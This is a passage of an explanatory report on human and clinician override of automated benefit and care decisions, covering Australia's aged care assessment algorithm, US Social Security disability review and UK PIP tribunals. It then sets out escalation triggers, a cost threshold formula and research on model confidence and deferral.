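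HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, reported that the department insists this process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* also calls the algorithm rules-based, but that description fits only part of it. In October 2025 a departmental official wrote in an email that the Aged Care Rules spell out the algorithm's first two layers but omit the regression equations that make up the third. Statisticians fit such equations to past cases, so this layer is more like a predictive system than an if-then rule. An applicant could not calculate her own level from the published rules, although the official thought that outside experts could examine the algorithm.

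A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which affects how long someone waits for the funding. Either result can be wrong on its own, and the priority may matter more for someone who is declining fast. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes a 91-year-old Melbourne man who died during a ten-month wait that the algorithm had classed as acceptable.

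Suppose an occupational therapist assesses Frank, a 78-year-old with Parkinson's disease. He can't get out of bed alone before his morning tablets take effect, but by eleven he can walk to the shops. His daughter gets him up each day and is about to move to another city. The therapist answers every question correctly, and the software returns level 3. She thinks he needs level 5, because he can't get up alone and the second layer may have treated his daughter's help as permanent.

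### How assessors lost the power to override

Six months before the launch, official guidance would have let the therapist act on that opinion. A May 2025 guide for the assessment workforce allowed assessors to accept or adjust the IAT's results, according to HelloCare, and the software had buttons for doing so. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the government had decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget, about a year before the guide appeared.

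The department set out the new limits in a manual released on October 31, 2025, the day before the programme began. An assessor who recommends ongoing home support has to accept the level the software returns. She can still override the result to recommend short-term care, such as restorative care, transition care after a hospital stay or end-of-life care. She can also override it to recommend residential care, as long as she isn't recommending ongoing home support as well. Assessors are asked for a reason when they override a result, and the department monitors who does so.

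The department's justification is legal. The Act requires the assessment delegate, the official who formally decides each classification, to follow the criteria in the rules. Rule 81-10 defines the criteria for each level, so in the department's view the delegate cannot award a different one. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, objected that the rule does not mention overriding. He sat on the committee that scrutinised the rules, and he said there had been no suggestion that guidelines would prevent overriding.

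Scarr is right about the wording, but a rule that fixes the criteria for every level can implicitly exclude other results. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later concluded that current law does not allow assessors to replace the system's decisions. Scarr's argument about the process is stronger, because senators scrutinised a list of criteria without being warned that it would end professional discretion.

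The department also lacked independent advice that the software was ready to work without human override. Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the data from the 2023 trial and gave its opinion mainly on whether they were fit for building a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. The firm thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Its review did not cover whether the system could perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker.

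The review also found that data on depression and incontinence were limited. Fewer than 3 percent of the 22,002 assessments used the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because few people met the conditions for using them. That is at most about 660 people for each scale, a small sample for studying how incontinence or depression adds to the needs of someone with a chronic illness.

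An assessor can still change her own answers. If someone finds an error, the delegate has to request a correction within 42 days of the decision, and in June 2026 the government changed how errors can be corrected. A correction would help Frank if the therapist had ticked the wrong box. If all her answers are right, she can either leave him on a level she believes is too low or distort her answers until the software returns a higher one. If many assessors do this, the department's data will make the algorithm look more accurate than it is, and its faults will be harder for the department to find.

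### Requests for review

An older person who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests for review of IAT decisions, according to Liao, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024-25 under the old system. The 989 requests came in over about seven months, so the monthly rate had risen roughly tenfold. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25, and if that pace continued, even then fewer than one assessment in a hundred led to a request.

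The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions, varied or set aside 132, and found that 102 requests had no legal standing. Applicants withdrew another 215. The other 65 finalised requests had no reported result.

The department changed the decision in 59 percent of the 224 requests decided on the merits, or 22 percent of all requests it finalised. Neither figure is an error rate for the software, since people choose whether to ask for a review. The 215 withdrawals could considerably affect how these figures should be interpreted. Some applicants may have obtained a new assessment instead, while others may have given up or died.

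The totals also don't show what the reviewers changed. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer and let the software calculate a new level. It is much less clear whether she can move Frank to level 5 when all his answers are right, because she has to follow the same rules as the delegate. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears further appeals, applies those rules too. An experienced clinician reviewing an Australian appeal may therefore agree with Frank's therapist and still be unable to change his funding.

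### The case for consistency

The government's main argument is that discretion led assessors to treat similar people differently. Senator Nita Green made this argument in a debate on July 2, 2026, transcribed in OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026). Under the earlier home care programme, assessors had wide discretion over funding and priority. In 2024-25 they approved about 20 to 25 percent of packages nationally at level 4, then the highest level, but the share reached 60 percent in some jurisdictions. By the time the new Act began, $4 billion in care funding was unspent in people's accounts.

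Senator Penny Allman-Payne of the Greens replied, correctly, that a higher share of level 4 packages in one place does not prove unfairness, because people there may have greater needs. Differences in illness alone are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 25 to 60 percent, though a figure could be extreme by chance in a small jurisdiction with few approvals. The department could test its claim by sending two assessors separately to the same applicants, or by comparing places after adjusting for people's conditions. Research from elsewhere gives the claim some support, since the doctors who checked each other's work capacity reports agreed poorly.

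Removing the override guarantees only that the same answers produce the same result. Two assessors may still answer differently about Frank, particularly if one visits at eight in the morning and the other at eleven. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* adds that each of the 11 validated tools has its own error rate, and that the errors compound when the IAT combines them. It also points out that no study has measured how well the assessments predict which services people later use or what happens to them. Without such a study, the software could be giving a whole group of similar people the same wrong level without anyone noticing.

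The government is also concerned about cost. Green said that unrestricted overrides would be expensive and, on departmental advice, could lengthen waits by an estimated five months. The estimate makes sense only if the department expects assessors to raise many classifications. Allman-Payne took this as support for her view that the government designed the IAT to reduce the cost of care. It could equally mean that assessors, who aren't responsible for the budget, would award more than people need. Nobody in the debate produced data that could distinguish between these explanations.

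The programme has limited places, so more money for Frank may mean a longer wait for someone else. Allman-Payne put the waiting list at 220,000 people. This is a good reason to limit overrides or to budget for them, but it doesn't affect whether level 3 is enough for Frank.

### Motor neurone disease and the escalation route

The clearest failures involved motor neurone disease, which destroys the nerves that control movement and often kills within two or three years of diagnosis. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) warned in April that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central issue, the algorithm. On June 3 the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease, after the IAT had repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent their cases were.

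The pathway uses the diagnosis as a proxy for how fast a person is declining. This is a sensible emergency measure, because someone newly diagnosed may still walk and dress well enough to receive a low priority. But it does not help someone declining just as fast from a different illness. A rule based on how much function a person has lost in the past three months would cover both, if assessors recorded that loss.

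On July 2 the government announced a broader route for what it called extenuating circumstances. If the IAT doesn't fully capture a person's complex situation, the case can go to the System Governor (the Act's title for the head of the department), who can adjust the result. Liao reports that the Older Persons Advocacy Network called this sensible but wanted independent advocates involved and a clear path of appeal. The Network also asked the government to allow for circumstances that change after the assessment, as they often do in chronic illness.

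Senator Anne Ruston's bill, which the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored, goes much further. It would let assessors replace the algorithm's result whenever their professional judgement differs from it. Decision notices would have to explain how the algorithm and the assessor's judgement each affected the outcome. Anyone assessed since November 1, 2025, could ask for a new assessment if they believed the algorithm had misclassified them.

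The Senate passed the bill on the day of the debate, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government opposes it and has a majority. It had not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still had no power to replace the tool's results.

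### The Ombudsman's report and the plans for 2027

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the Ombudsman's report of October 26, 2026, which found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. The report also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers lead to a result. The department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated income calculations to pursue welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. The first recommendation was to let people affected by an automated decision challenge it, read a plain explanation of it and inspect the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was to have an oversight body audit such decisions.

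The department published information about the classification algorithm on October 6. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment result. A simple test would be to give an independent statistician the published material and a hundred anonymised sets of answers, and compare her results with the department's.

The two sides also disagree about testing. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the IAT questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. In the July debate, Ruston said the department had confirmed to senators that the algorithm was never part of the live trial and that only the department had tested it.

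These accounts are compatible. The trial's primary goal was to collect data for refining the classification system, and a large set of answers is useful for building an algorithm. But the figure of 22,000 doesn't show whether the finished algorithm works. To test that, the department would need to compare the algorithm's results with independent clinical judgements of the same people, or with how those people fared on the funding they received.

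The Ombudsman did not supply that evidence either, as the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The Ombudsman's criticisms concern the law, the lack of explanation and the absence of a remedy. Someone who believes the algorithm is usually right could accept all of these criticisms, since somebody must have the authority to correct even rare errors.

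The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute a different decision. This recommendation differs from both the bill and the government's route in who would hold the power and when they could use it.

| Proposal | Who could change the result | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override bill | The assessor | Whenever her professional judgement differs from the result | Passed by the Senate in July 2026, but not law by late October |
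| Ombudsman's recommendation | The assessment delegate | When the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests | The department "noted" it and pointed to its own route |
| Government's escalation route | The System Governor | In exceptional circumstances | Expected to begin in January 2027 |

None of these guarantees a clinician review in the sense used here. Some assessors aren't clinicians, and the System Governor is an administrator. Green did not mention a clinician when describing the escalation route, although the person deciding whether Frank's case is exceptional will need to know how Parkinson's disease affects people in the morning. The government could fix this by requiring the System Governor to obtain and record the advice of a clinician who has assessed the applicant.

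In November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring causes severe delays and pushes vulnerable people into residential care or hospital too early. Yesil, a physician, adds that an override would not repair the scoring. A person whose assessor is timid, rushed or inexperienced would still get the algorithm's result. The government has announced an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and expects to table the report in the first half of 2027. That review could answer the question of accuracy the Ombudsman left open.

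### Consultants, judges and medical experts in US disability claims

In Social Security disability claims, clinicians have the most influence at the start, when a medical or psychological consultant works with the state examiner. Federal law requires the Social Security Administration to make every reasonable effort to have a physician, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical part of the review. The consultant reads the file and assesses what the claimant can still do despite the illness, such as how long they can stand or concentrate. The consultant rarely meets the claimant, but the agency can pay for an examination by another doctor if the records are inadequate.

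If the agency refuses the claim, a different examiner and consultant repeat the process at reconsideration. The claimant can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who has no medical training but can reject the findings of both consultants. For claims filed since March 2017, the judge gives the treating clinician's opinion no automatic priority and weighs every medical opinion mainly by how well its author supports it and how consistent it is with the other evidence.

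The judge may also call a medical expert, who testifies or answers written questions but has no vote. Suppose a woman with MS claims that fatigue would make her miss two days of work a week. An expert neurologist can explain that such fatigue is common in MS and that a normal strength test doesn't rule it out. The judge decides whether this woman's fatigue is as severe as she describes.

At one step, the judge can't award benefits without medical support. SSA publishes a list of impairments severe enough to qualify someone automatically, and a claimant whose illness is not on the list can qualify if it is medically equal to one that is. The judge needs supporting evidence from an agency consultant, a medical expert or the medical staff of SSA's Appeals Council to find that the illness is equal, but not to find that it isn't. This matters for fibromyalgia and ME/CFS, which have no listing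 of their own. Insurance rules require a clinician for a refusal, whereas this requirement applies only to an award. The judge can still award benefits at a later step, without an expert, if she finds that the claimant's limitations rule out any job.

A hearing also suits progressive illness better than the earlier paper reviews do. The judge generally considers the period up to the date of the decision, so a claimant whose MS has worsened since the refusal can rely on the new evidence. For benefits that depend on past contributions, however, the claimant may have to show that she became disabled before her insured status ran out. In the mid-2020s, around 15 percent of reconsiderations led to an award, while judges awarded benefits in about half of the cases they disposed of, or closer to three in five excluding dismissals. Much of the difference may come from later evidence and from meeting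 the claimant, so it does not show that the consultants were wrong on the files they had.

SSA uses software mainly to sort claims and find evidence. Since 2008, it has used a predictive model to identify new claims that are very likely to succeed, so that state agencies can decide them quickly. A newer program, IMAGEN, turns medical records into searchable text and highlights passages that may be relevant. Another, Insight, checks hearing decisions for missing steps and internal inconsistencies. None of these programs was designed to issue refusals. IMAGEN probably deserves the closest attention in chronic illness cases, because a consultant with a thousand pages to read may rely on the highlighted passages and miss an old letter that the software did not highlight.

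### The doctor on the UK tribunal

At the first stage of a PIP claim, a contractor's health professional, often a nurse, physiotherapist or occupational therapist, recommends which descriptors apply. A case manager at DWP, who isn't normally a clinician, then makes the decision. The case manager can depart from the report or ask the contractor's health professionals for more advice.

A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask for a mandatory reconsideration by another DWP official. No clinician has to take part, so an official without clinical training may have to choose between the original assessor's report and a new letter from the claimant's neurologist.

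If the claimant appeals again, the case goes to an independent tribunal that normally consists of a judge, a doctor and a member with experience of disability. All three question the claimant and decide together, by a majority if necessary. The doctor can ask why someone with severe pain takes only a mild painkiller, and will recognise a good answer, for example that stronger drugs damaged her kidneys. The doctor can't physically examine the claimant at the hearing. The tribunal replaces DWP's decision with its own and may lower an award as well as raise it, so a claimant who already has an award risks having it reduced.

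The tribunal can consider only the circumstances at the time of DWP's decision. If a woman's MS worsened between a refusal in March and a hearing in November, the tribunal must assess her condition as it was in March, though it can use later evidence about her condition at that time. For the decline to be considered, she must make a new claim, or report a change if she already has an award. A US judge could usually consider the decline in the same appeal.

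The doctor also can't add points just because the total seems too low. A claimant needs eight points to get the standard rate for the daily living part of PIP, and one with seven gets nothing, even if the doctor is sure that the claimant needs help. Like the Australian system, PIP turns a set of answers into a result by a formula that reviewers can't override. Each PIP descriptor calls for judgement, such as whether someone can cook safely, but the descriptors and points are public, so a clinician who changes a descriptor knows how the change will affect the result. Frank's therapist makes similar judgements but can't tell how the regression equations will use them.

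Another UK test, the Work Capability Assessment, determines whether illness limits someone's ability to work, and it includes the kind of exception that Australia is planning. A claimant who scores too few points can still qualify if finding her fit for work would create a substantial risk to her own or someone else's health. On appeal, the tribunal can apply this exception itself. Australia's escalation route would instead give the equivalent power to the head of the department whose software produced the result.

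In the mid-2020s, roughly a quarter of PIP reconsiderations changed the award, while about two-thirds of appeals decided at a hearing went in the claimant's favour. DWP can improve an award after someone appeals but before the hearing, and those cases don't count as tribunal decisions.

UK law permits much more automation than DWP applies to PIP. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer for which an official is responsible to make benefit decisions, but health professionals still choose the PIP descriptors and case managers decide the awards. DWP has used AI to sort work, such as by scanning incoming letters so that staff can reach vulnerable people sooner. Even if a computer chose the descriptors, claimants would keep their right of appeal, and the tribunal's doctor could replace any choice they considered clinically wrong.

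## Setting the criteria for escalation to a clinician

A doctor normally sits on every PIP appeal that reaches a UK tribunal. An insurer or agency with thousands of appeals and few clinicians usually wants a cheaper system in which clerks and software settle some appeals and pass on the rest. It should first define the triggers that send a case to a clinician regardless of any risk score, then decide how to use a risk score to select more cases from the rest. It should set reviewer numbers and deadlines last, because an organisation that starts from the reviewers it already employs will write criteria to fit them.

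Legal duties override any calculation about when to escalate. A Medicare Advantage plan, for example, must have a physician decide every appeal of a denial for lack of medical necessity.

### Triggers that no score can cancel

A clerk or a simple program must be able to apply each trigger, because someone who isn't a clinician would have to make any clinical judgement it required. The periods in the table are illustrative, and a programme should adjust them to the illnesses it covers.

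| Trigger | Wording a clerk can apply | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed refusal on clinical grounds | The result gives less than the person asked for, and the reason concerns her health or abilities | The insurer labels the reason administrative |
| Interruption of continuing treatment | She had this treatment or care in the past six months, and the result would end, cut or delay it | Another insurer paid for it, so no claim shows it |
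| Rapid decline | In the past three months she went into hospital or lost the ability to do a daily task alone | Nobody recorded what she could do before |
| Treating clinician's disagreement | A clinician who treats her gives a clinical reason against the refusal | Her clinic has no time to write |
| Missing history | A required entry in the file is still blank after ten working days of searching | The entry exists but is wrong |
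| Patient's request | She ticks a box on the appeal form | She doesn't know that asking could help |

The triggers overlap on purpose, since they fail in different circumstances. If Ruth's insurer labels its refusal "incomplete file", the first trigger won't escalate her appeal, but the second will because she has taken the drug for three years.

Language models have made the fourth trigger much easier to set off, because a clinic can now produce a signed objection in minutes. Before long, nearly every appeal may include one. An insurer could reasonably require the letter to address the stated reason for refusal, and could let software check this, as long as doubtful letters go to the reviewing clinician.

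The patient's request is the trigger that administrators are most likely to resist. If every patient ticks the box, clinicians will see every appeal and the other criteria will be pointless. A five-minute review by a nurse could limit the workload when a request seems to involve only a contract exclusion. The other triggers are still needed because the people who tick the box will tend to be those who already know how to press a claim. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act as patient advocates, cites evidence that patients in households with incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial.

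Missing history needs its own escalation trigger because a model can't detect a conflict with a fact it never received. *OpenGray* (2026) tested AI systems that plan radiotherapy, including on cases with contradictory planning goals that the system should have escalated to a human. A language model escalated none of 25 contradictions involving overlapping anatomy when given a reduced summary, and all 25 when given a full one. The comparison is confounded because the reduced-summary cases also contained an outdated note and the full summary added details of the radiation beams. Arithmetic checks without a language model escalated all 15 contradictory scenarios in a development set and none of the 10 workable ones.

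The insurer should build the triggers for escalation into its workflow software rather than leave the decision to a model. In one part of χ-Bench, Chen and colleagues had one AI agent act for the clinic and another for the insurer on 23 simulated requests. Five required a conversation between the treating doctor and the insurer's doctor. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.5, requested none of these five conversations, though they held two others unprompted. If the software blocks a refusal letter until a clinician has opened the case, the safeguard works whichever model the insurer uses.

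### What a list of diagnoses misses

A list of diagnoses is easier to program than any of these triggers. The insurer lists illnesses such as Crohn's disease, MS and diabetes, and sends every appeal from a patient with one of them to a clinician. This escalates far too many cases, because nearly everyone in a programme for chronic illness would have a listed illness, and they can also appeal over a wrong billing code or a missing signature.

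It also misses people. Some have no diagnosis yet, and others are in trouble because of several moderate illnesses that would not qualify separately.

SSA has used a diagnosis list since 2008, though for a different purpose. Its Compassionate Allowances initiative speeds up claims from people with conditions so severe that approval is likely. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *SSA's Compassionate Allowance Initiative* (2017) that the initiative's software mainly searched claims for key words, so it could miss an eligible claim if a term was wrong or misspelled. ThinkAdvisor (2017) gives the example of an applicant who wrote "leiomysarcoma" for leiomyosarcoma, a cancer of smooth muscle.

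A language model would catch that misspelling today. A harder problem was that SSA had been relying on patient advocates to propose conditions for the list, so it could overlook an illness that had no advocates. Nearly a third of its descriptions of the listed conditions were at least five years old. SSA has since published a procedure for proposing conditions and updated the descriptions. The list grew from 50 conditions to 225 by 2017, and it now has 314, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security Administration adds 14 illnesses to compassionate allowances list*.

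Even a long list of diagnoses can't show how ill a particular person is or what her appeal is about. A short list is still useful as an extra trigger for clinician review of diseases that nearly always progress fast, such as motor neurone disease. For other illnesses, the diagnosis works better as one of several inputs to the risk score.

### When a review is worth its cost

After the triggers are applied, software can approve any remaining appeal that meets the rules. The rest are mostly refusals that look administrative, but some involve a clinical question. A risk score estimates how likely each of these refusals is to be wrong, and the insurer has to decide how high that estimate must be to justify a clinician's time.

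Whether to escalate a case depends on the chance *p* that the result is wrong, the chance *d* that a clinician who reviews a wrong result corrects it, the loss *L* that the error causes, and *c*, the cost of the review plus the harm from any delay.

Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the insurer spends *c*, and an error remains only if the clinician misses it, so the expected total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review is the better choice when this total is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. The insurer should therefore escalate an appeal when *p* exceeds *c* / (*d* × *L*).

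Suppose a review takes half an hour of a physician's time at $200 an hour, and the average delay does $50 of harm, so *c* is $150. The physician corrects 70 percent of the wrong results she sees, and a wrong refusal costs the patient $6,000, which is *L*. The threshold is 150 ÷ (0.7 × 6,000), or 3.6 percent. If the illness is chronic and the same harm recurs yearly for five years, *L* is $30,000 and the threshold falls to 0.7 percent.

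*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the same rule more generally: consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. The simple version of the rule omits two factors that raise the threshold. Chronic illness files take longer to read, and a two-hour review would bring *c* to $450 and the threshold for the $30,000 case to 2.1 percent. Clinicians can also overturn correct decisions. If the physician in the $6,000 example wrongly reverses 2 percent of correct refusals, at a cost of $2,000 each, the threshold rises from 3.6 to about 4.5 percent.

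SSA's reviews of disability approvals show that a low threshold for review can still be worthwhile. According to SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, the agency conducted about 358,000 reviews in fiscal year 2024, nearly all of them before it started paying a new award. They cost $74 million including later appeals, or about $207 each. Only 1.6 percent led to a changed decision, and SSA expects about 3,200 changes to survive appeal. But the agency estimates lifetime savings of $919 million, or roughly $290,000 for each lasting correction. The reviews would break even at one lasting correction per 1,400 reviews, and SSA expects about one per 113.

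### Who sets the loss

The loss in SSA's calculation is the money the government would have paid to people who didn't qualify. A person who is wrongly refused can lose a similar amount, but the law treats the two errors differently. As SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) explains, SSA must review at least half of new disability approvals, and it uses a predictive model to find those most likely to be wrong. Its targeted reviews of denials are discretionary. State agencies must correct the mistakes found in these reviews, but the mistakes don't count against their accuracy ratings.

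Tools for finding wrong refusals already exist. SSA's *Annual Data for Disability Denial Reviews*, which goes back to fiscal year 2013, describes a statistical model that selects medical denials with a highly error-prone profile. SSA has a fair reason to check approvals more often, since nobody appeals a wrongful award, but those checks don't help refused claimants who never appeal.

An insurer has an even stronger reason to undervalue wrong refusals. Wrongly refusing a $40,000 drug saves the insurer $40,000, less any hospital bills that follow, and a different insurer may pay some of those if the patient changes jobs. If *L* is negative, the formula never sends a case to a clinician. *L* therefore has to measure the patient's loss, and the insurer shouldn't set it alone. A regulator, or a panel that includes patients and treating clinicians, could publish standard values for common harms,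 such as a missed dose or a month without help at home.

Standard values would also be fairer. If *L* included each patient's actual lost wages, a lawyer's appeal would reach a clinician sooner than that of a retired cleaner with the same illness. Other harms have no sensible dollar value. Ruth can't regrow a length of bowel, and a man who moves into residential care because he lost his home help may never move back. Where a wrong refusal could cause death or permanent harm, a trigger for escalation is better than an estimate in dollars. Restricting escalation to exceptional circumstances, as Australia plans to do in aged care, in effect sets a very high threshold without specifying *L*.

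For the remaining cases, the insurer can halve and double *L* to see how much the choice matters. Doubling *L* halves the threshold. An appeal that meets the threshold only at the higher value is a close case, and escalating it is safer because the illness lasts for years.

### An invented comparison of a filter and full review

In this invented example, an insurer receives 10,000 appeals in a year, 2,000 of them against wrong refusals. Its clinicians correct 80 percent of the wrong refusals they see. The insurer is considering a filter that would send the clinicians 3,000 of the appeals, including 60 percent of those against wrong refusals.

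| | Filter | Review of every case |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals reviewed | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals a clinician sees | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Corrected | 960 | 1,600 |
| Left uncorrected | 1,040 | 400 |
| Cost at $150 a review | $450,000 | $1,500,000 |

Of the 1,040 errors that remain with the filter, clinicians saw 240 and missed them. The other 800 never reached a clinician, so better review could not have corrected them.

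The filter saves $1.05 million but leaves 640 more people wrongly refused, a saving of about $1,640 for each additional wrong refusal. If a wrong refusal costs the patient $6,000, the filter costs patients more than it saves. A filter that escalated the same number of appeals would need to catch about 89 percent of the wrong refusals to be worth using.

The threshold formula supports the same conclusion. Of the 7,000 appeals that the filter holds back from clinicians, 800 (11.4 percent) are wrongly refused. That is above the threshold even when it is rounded up to 4 percent, so clinicians ought to see the whole group.

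Full review looks less attractive if it overloads the clinicians. If they rushed through all 10,000 files and corrected only half of the wrong refusals, 1,000 errors would remain. That is hardly better than the result with the filter, and full review would cost more than three times as much. This is the best argument for being selective, and it depends on how much review quality falls as workload rises. An insurer can measure that with its own reviewers before deciding.

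### Models that hand over difficult cases

Machine learning researchers call one version of this problem selective prediction, in which a model answers some questions and abstains on the rest. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate on those. Suppose a model would be wrong on 10 appeals out of 100, and it abstains on the 20 it is least sure of. If those 20 include 8 of the errors, its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 2 in 80, or 2.5 percent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits the statistician Chow with formalising this trade-off between errors and abstentions.

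Learning to defer also accounts for the person who receives the case. The system hands over a case when the expert is likely to improve the decision enough to justify the cost of review, so it has to estimate *d* as well as *p*. This matters in close cases. If five good clinicians would split three to two, the model may be very unsure, but one more opinion might not settle much. The model may be just as unsure about a file with a missing drug history, but a clinician can resolve that in ten minutes by phoning the gastroenterologist.

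Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, trace this idea to work from 2018 and 2020 that trained a model and its deferral rule together on past data. Their own method uses expert reviews, as they come in, to learn when to trust an existing language model. They point out that this kind of learning has a serious weakness, because the system finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviewed it. Suppose the software does well on its first few appeals about home oxygen and starts settling all of them without review. If it then gets many of them wrong, nobody finds out, and the errors don't appear in its record.

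Saketos and colleagues' remedy is to have the system assume the lowest accuracy that is plausible for each level of confidence, given the reviews so far. With no reviews, it assumes zero accuracy. An insurer could apply the same principle by sending every appeal of a new type to a clinician until there are enough results to trust the software. The insurer would still need to audit cases that were not escalated. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions and assumed that the experts were always right, but clinicians reviewing appeals sometimes make mistakes.

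### Why a model's confidence can mislead

A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for *p*. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy in four models. The gap was 16 to 27 percentage points for the confidence the models expressed in words. It was 3 to 11 points for the models' internal probabilities after the researchers calibrated them, which means adjusting them against known answers. Even the smallest gap is about four times the 0.7 percent threshold.

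Calibration can also fail when the cases change. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* cites earlier work in which raw confidence became unreliable on questions from an unfamiliar source. For an insurer, a new class of drug or a change in the clinical guidelines could suddenly have this effect.

Poor calibration matters less if the insurer only wants to rank appeals. As *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes, rescaling scores without changing their order doesn't change which cases a model abstains on. But the threshold formula requires an accurate probability. If the score is 2 percent when the true probability is 6 percent, the appeal may stay with the software when a clinician should have reviewed it.

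Overall calibration may hide differences between groups. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which tested models in African languages, cites a finding that a single cut-off accepts more requests in English than in other languages. The researchers recalibrated the scores for each language, which made them more accurate on average. This didn't increase the share of questions that a model could answer at its English error rate, because the model was no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The same could be true for people with rare illnesses, or with four common ones. An insurer should check the errors in such groups separately, and escalate the whole group if the score can't separate right decisions from wrong ones within it.

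Confidence scores can still be useful. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) trained models to state their confidence more accurately when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. At a fixed confidence threshold, these models made fewer wrong recommendations than the comparison methods because they abstained when unsure.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a sound way to choose a cut-off for any score. The insurer takes a set of cases with known correct answers and calculates the error rate among the cases each possible cut-off would accept. It adds a margin for chance, then picks the loosest cut-off that stays under its target. Because of the margin, stricter targets require more cases. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is under 3.6 percent at a cut-off chosen in advance, an insurer needs at least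 83 accepted cases with no errors, and for 0.7 percent it needs at least 418.

This method controls the average error among accepted cases, whereas the formula applies to each case. An accepted group with an average error of 1 percent could include a band of appeals near the cut-off in which 8 percent of refusals are wrong. The insurer should test that band separately.

### A simulation of choosing cases by confidence or by payment

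Even a well-calibrated score can send clinicians the wrong cases if it ignores *L*. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, found an example in hospital billing. Their software read discharge summaries from a Boston hospital and assigned diagnosis codes, which help determine what the hospital is paid. They then simulated a human coder who checked some admissions and fixed every error in them. The table gives the percentage reduction in payment error for each way of choosing which admissions to check.

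| Share reviewed | Random choice | Lowest confidence | Largest estimated financial effect | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0 | 8.0 | 27.2 | 30.1 |
| 20% | 20.0 | 19.7 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| 50% | 50.1 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 79.4 |

At a 20 percent review rate, choosing admissions by confidence did no better than picking them at random. The software's confidence scores were well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of under one percentage point, and identified doubtful codes fairly well. But those codes were often not the ones attached to large payments.

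"Payment error" here is a weighted score rather than a sum of dollars. A wrongly added code counts half as much as a missed one, and both count more if the code tends to appear in expensive admissions. When the researchers removed codes one at a time, only 6 of the 20 they tested changed any admission's US payment group. The winning method chose admissions by estimating the same score the researchers used to judge the results, so part of its advantage came from the choice of score.

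It also improved plain accuracy. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added codes, it reached 0.742, against 0.679 for choosing by confidence. This is probably because expensive admissions have more codes, and therefore more errors to fix. They would presumably also take longer to check, which the simulation ignored. The result holds up reasonably well when reviewers make mistakes. If they failed to correct 30 percent of the errors, the reduction at a 20 percent review rate was still 30.2 percent.

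In appeals too, ranking cases by uncertainty can send the wrong ones to a clinician. Suppose one refusal has a 20 percent chance of being wrong and would cost the patient $500, while another has a 4 percent chance and would cost her $30,000. A system that ranks by uncertainty puts the first above the second. With *d* at 0.7, reviewing the first is worth $70, less than the $150 the review costs, while reviewing the second is worth $840.

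Neither the 43.2 percent figure nor the use of payment to measure importance applies to these appeals. An insurer that ranked appeals by its own financial exposure would send its clinicians those for the most expensive drugs and leave those for incontinence pads and physiotherapy to the software. The ranking has to be based on harm to the patient, because a cheap item can prevent a fall that is expensive to treat.

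### Models trained on past appeals

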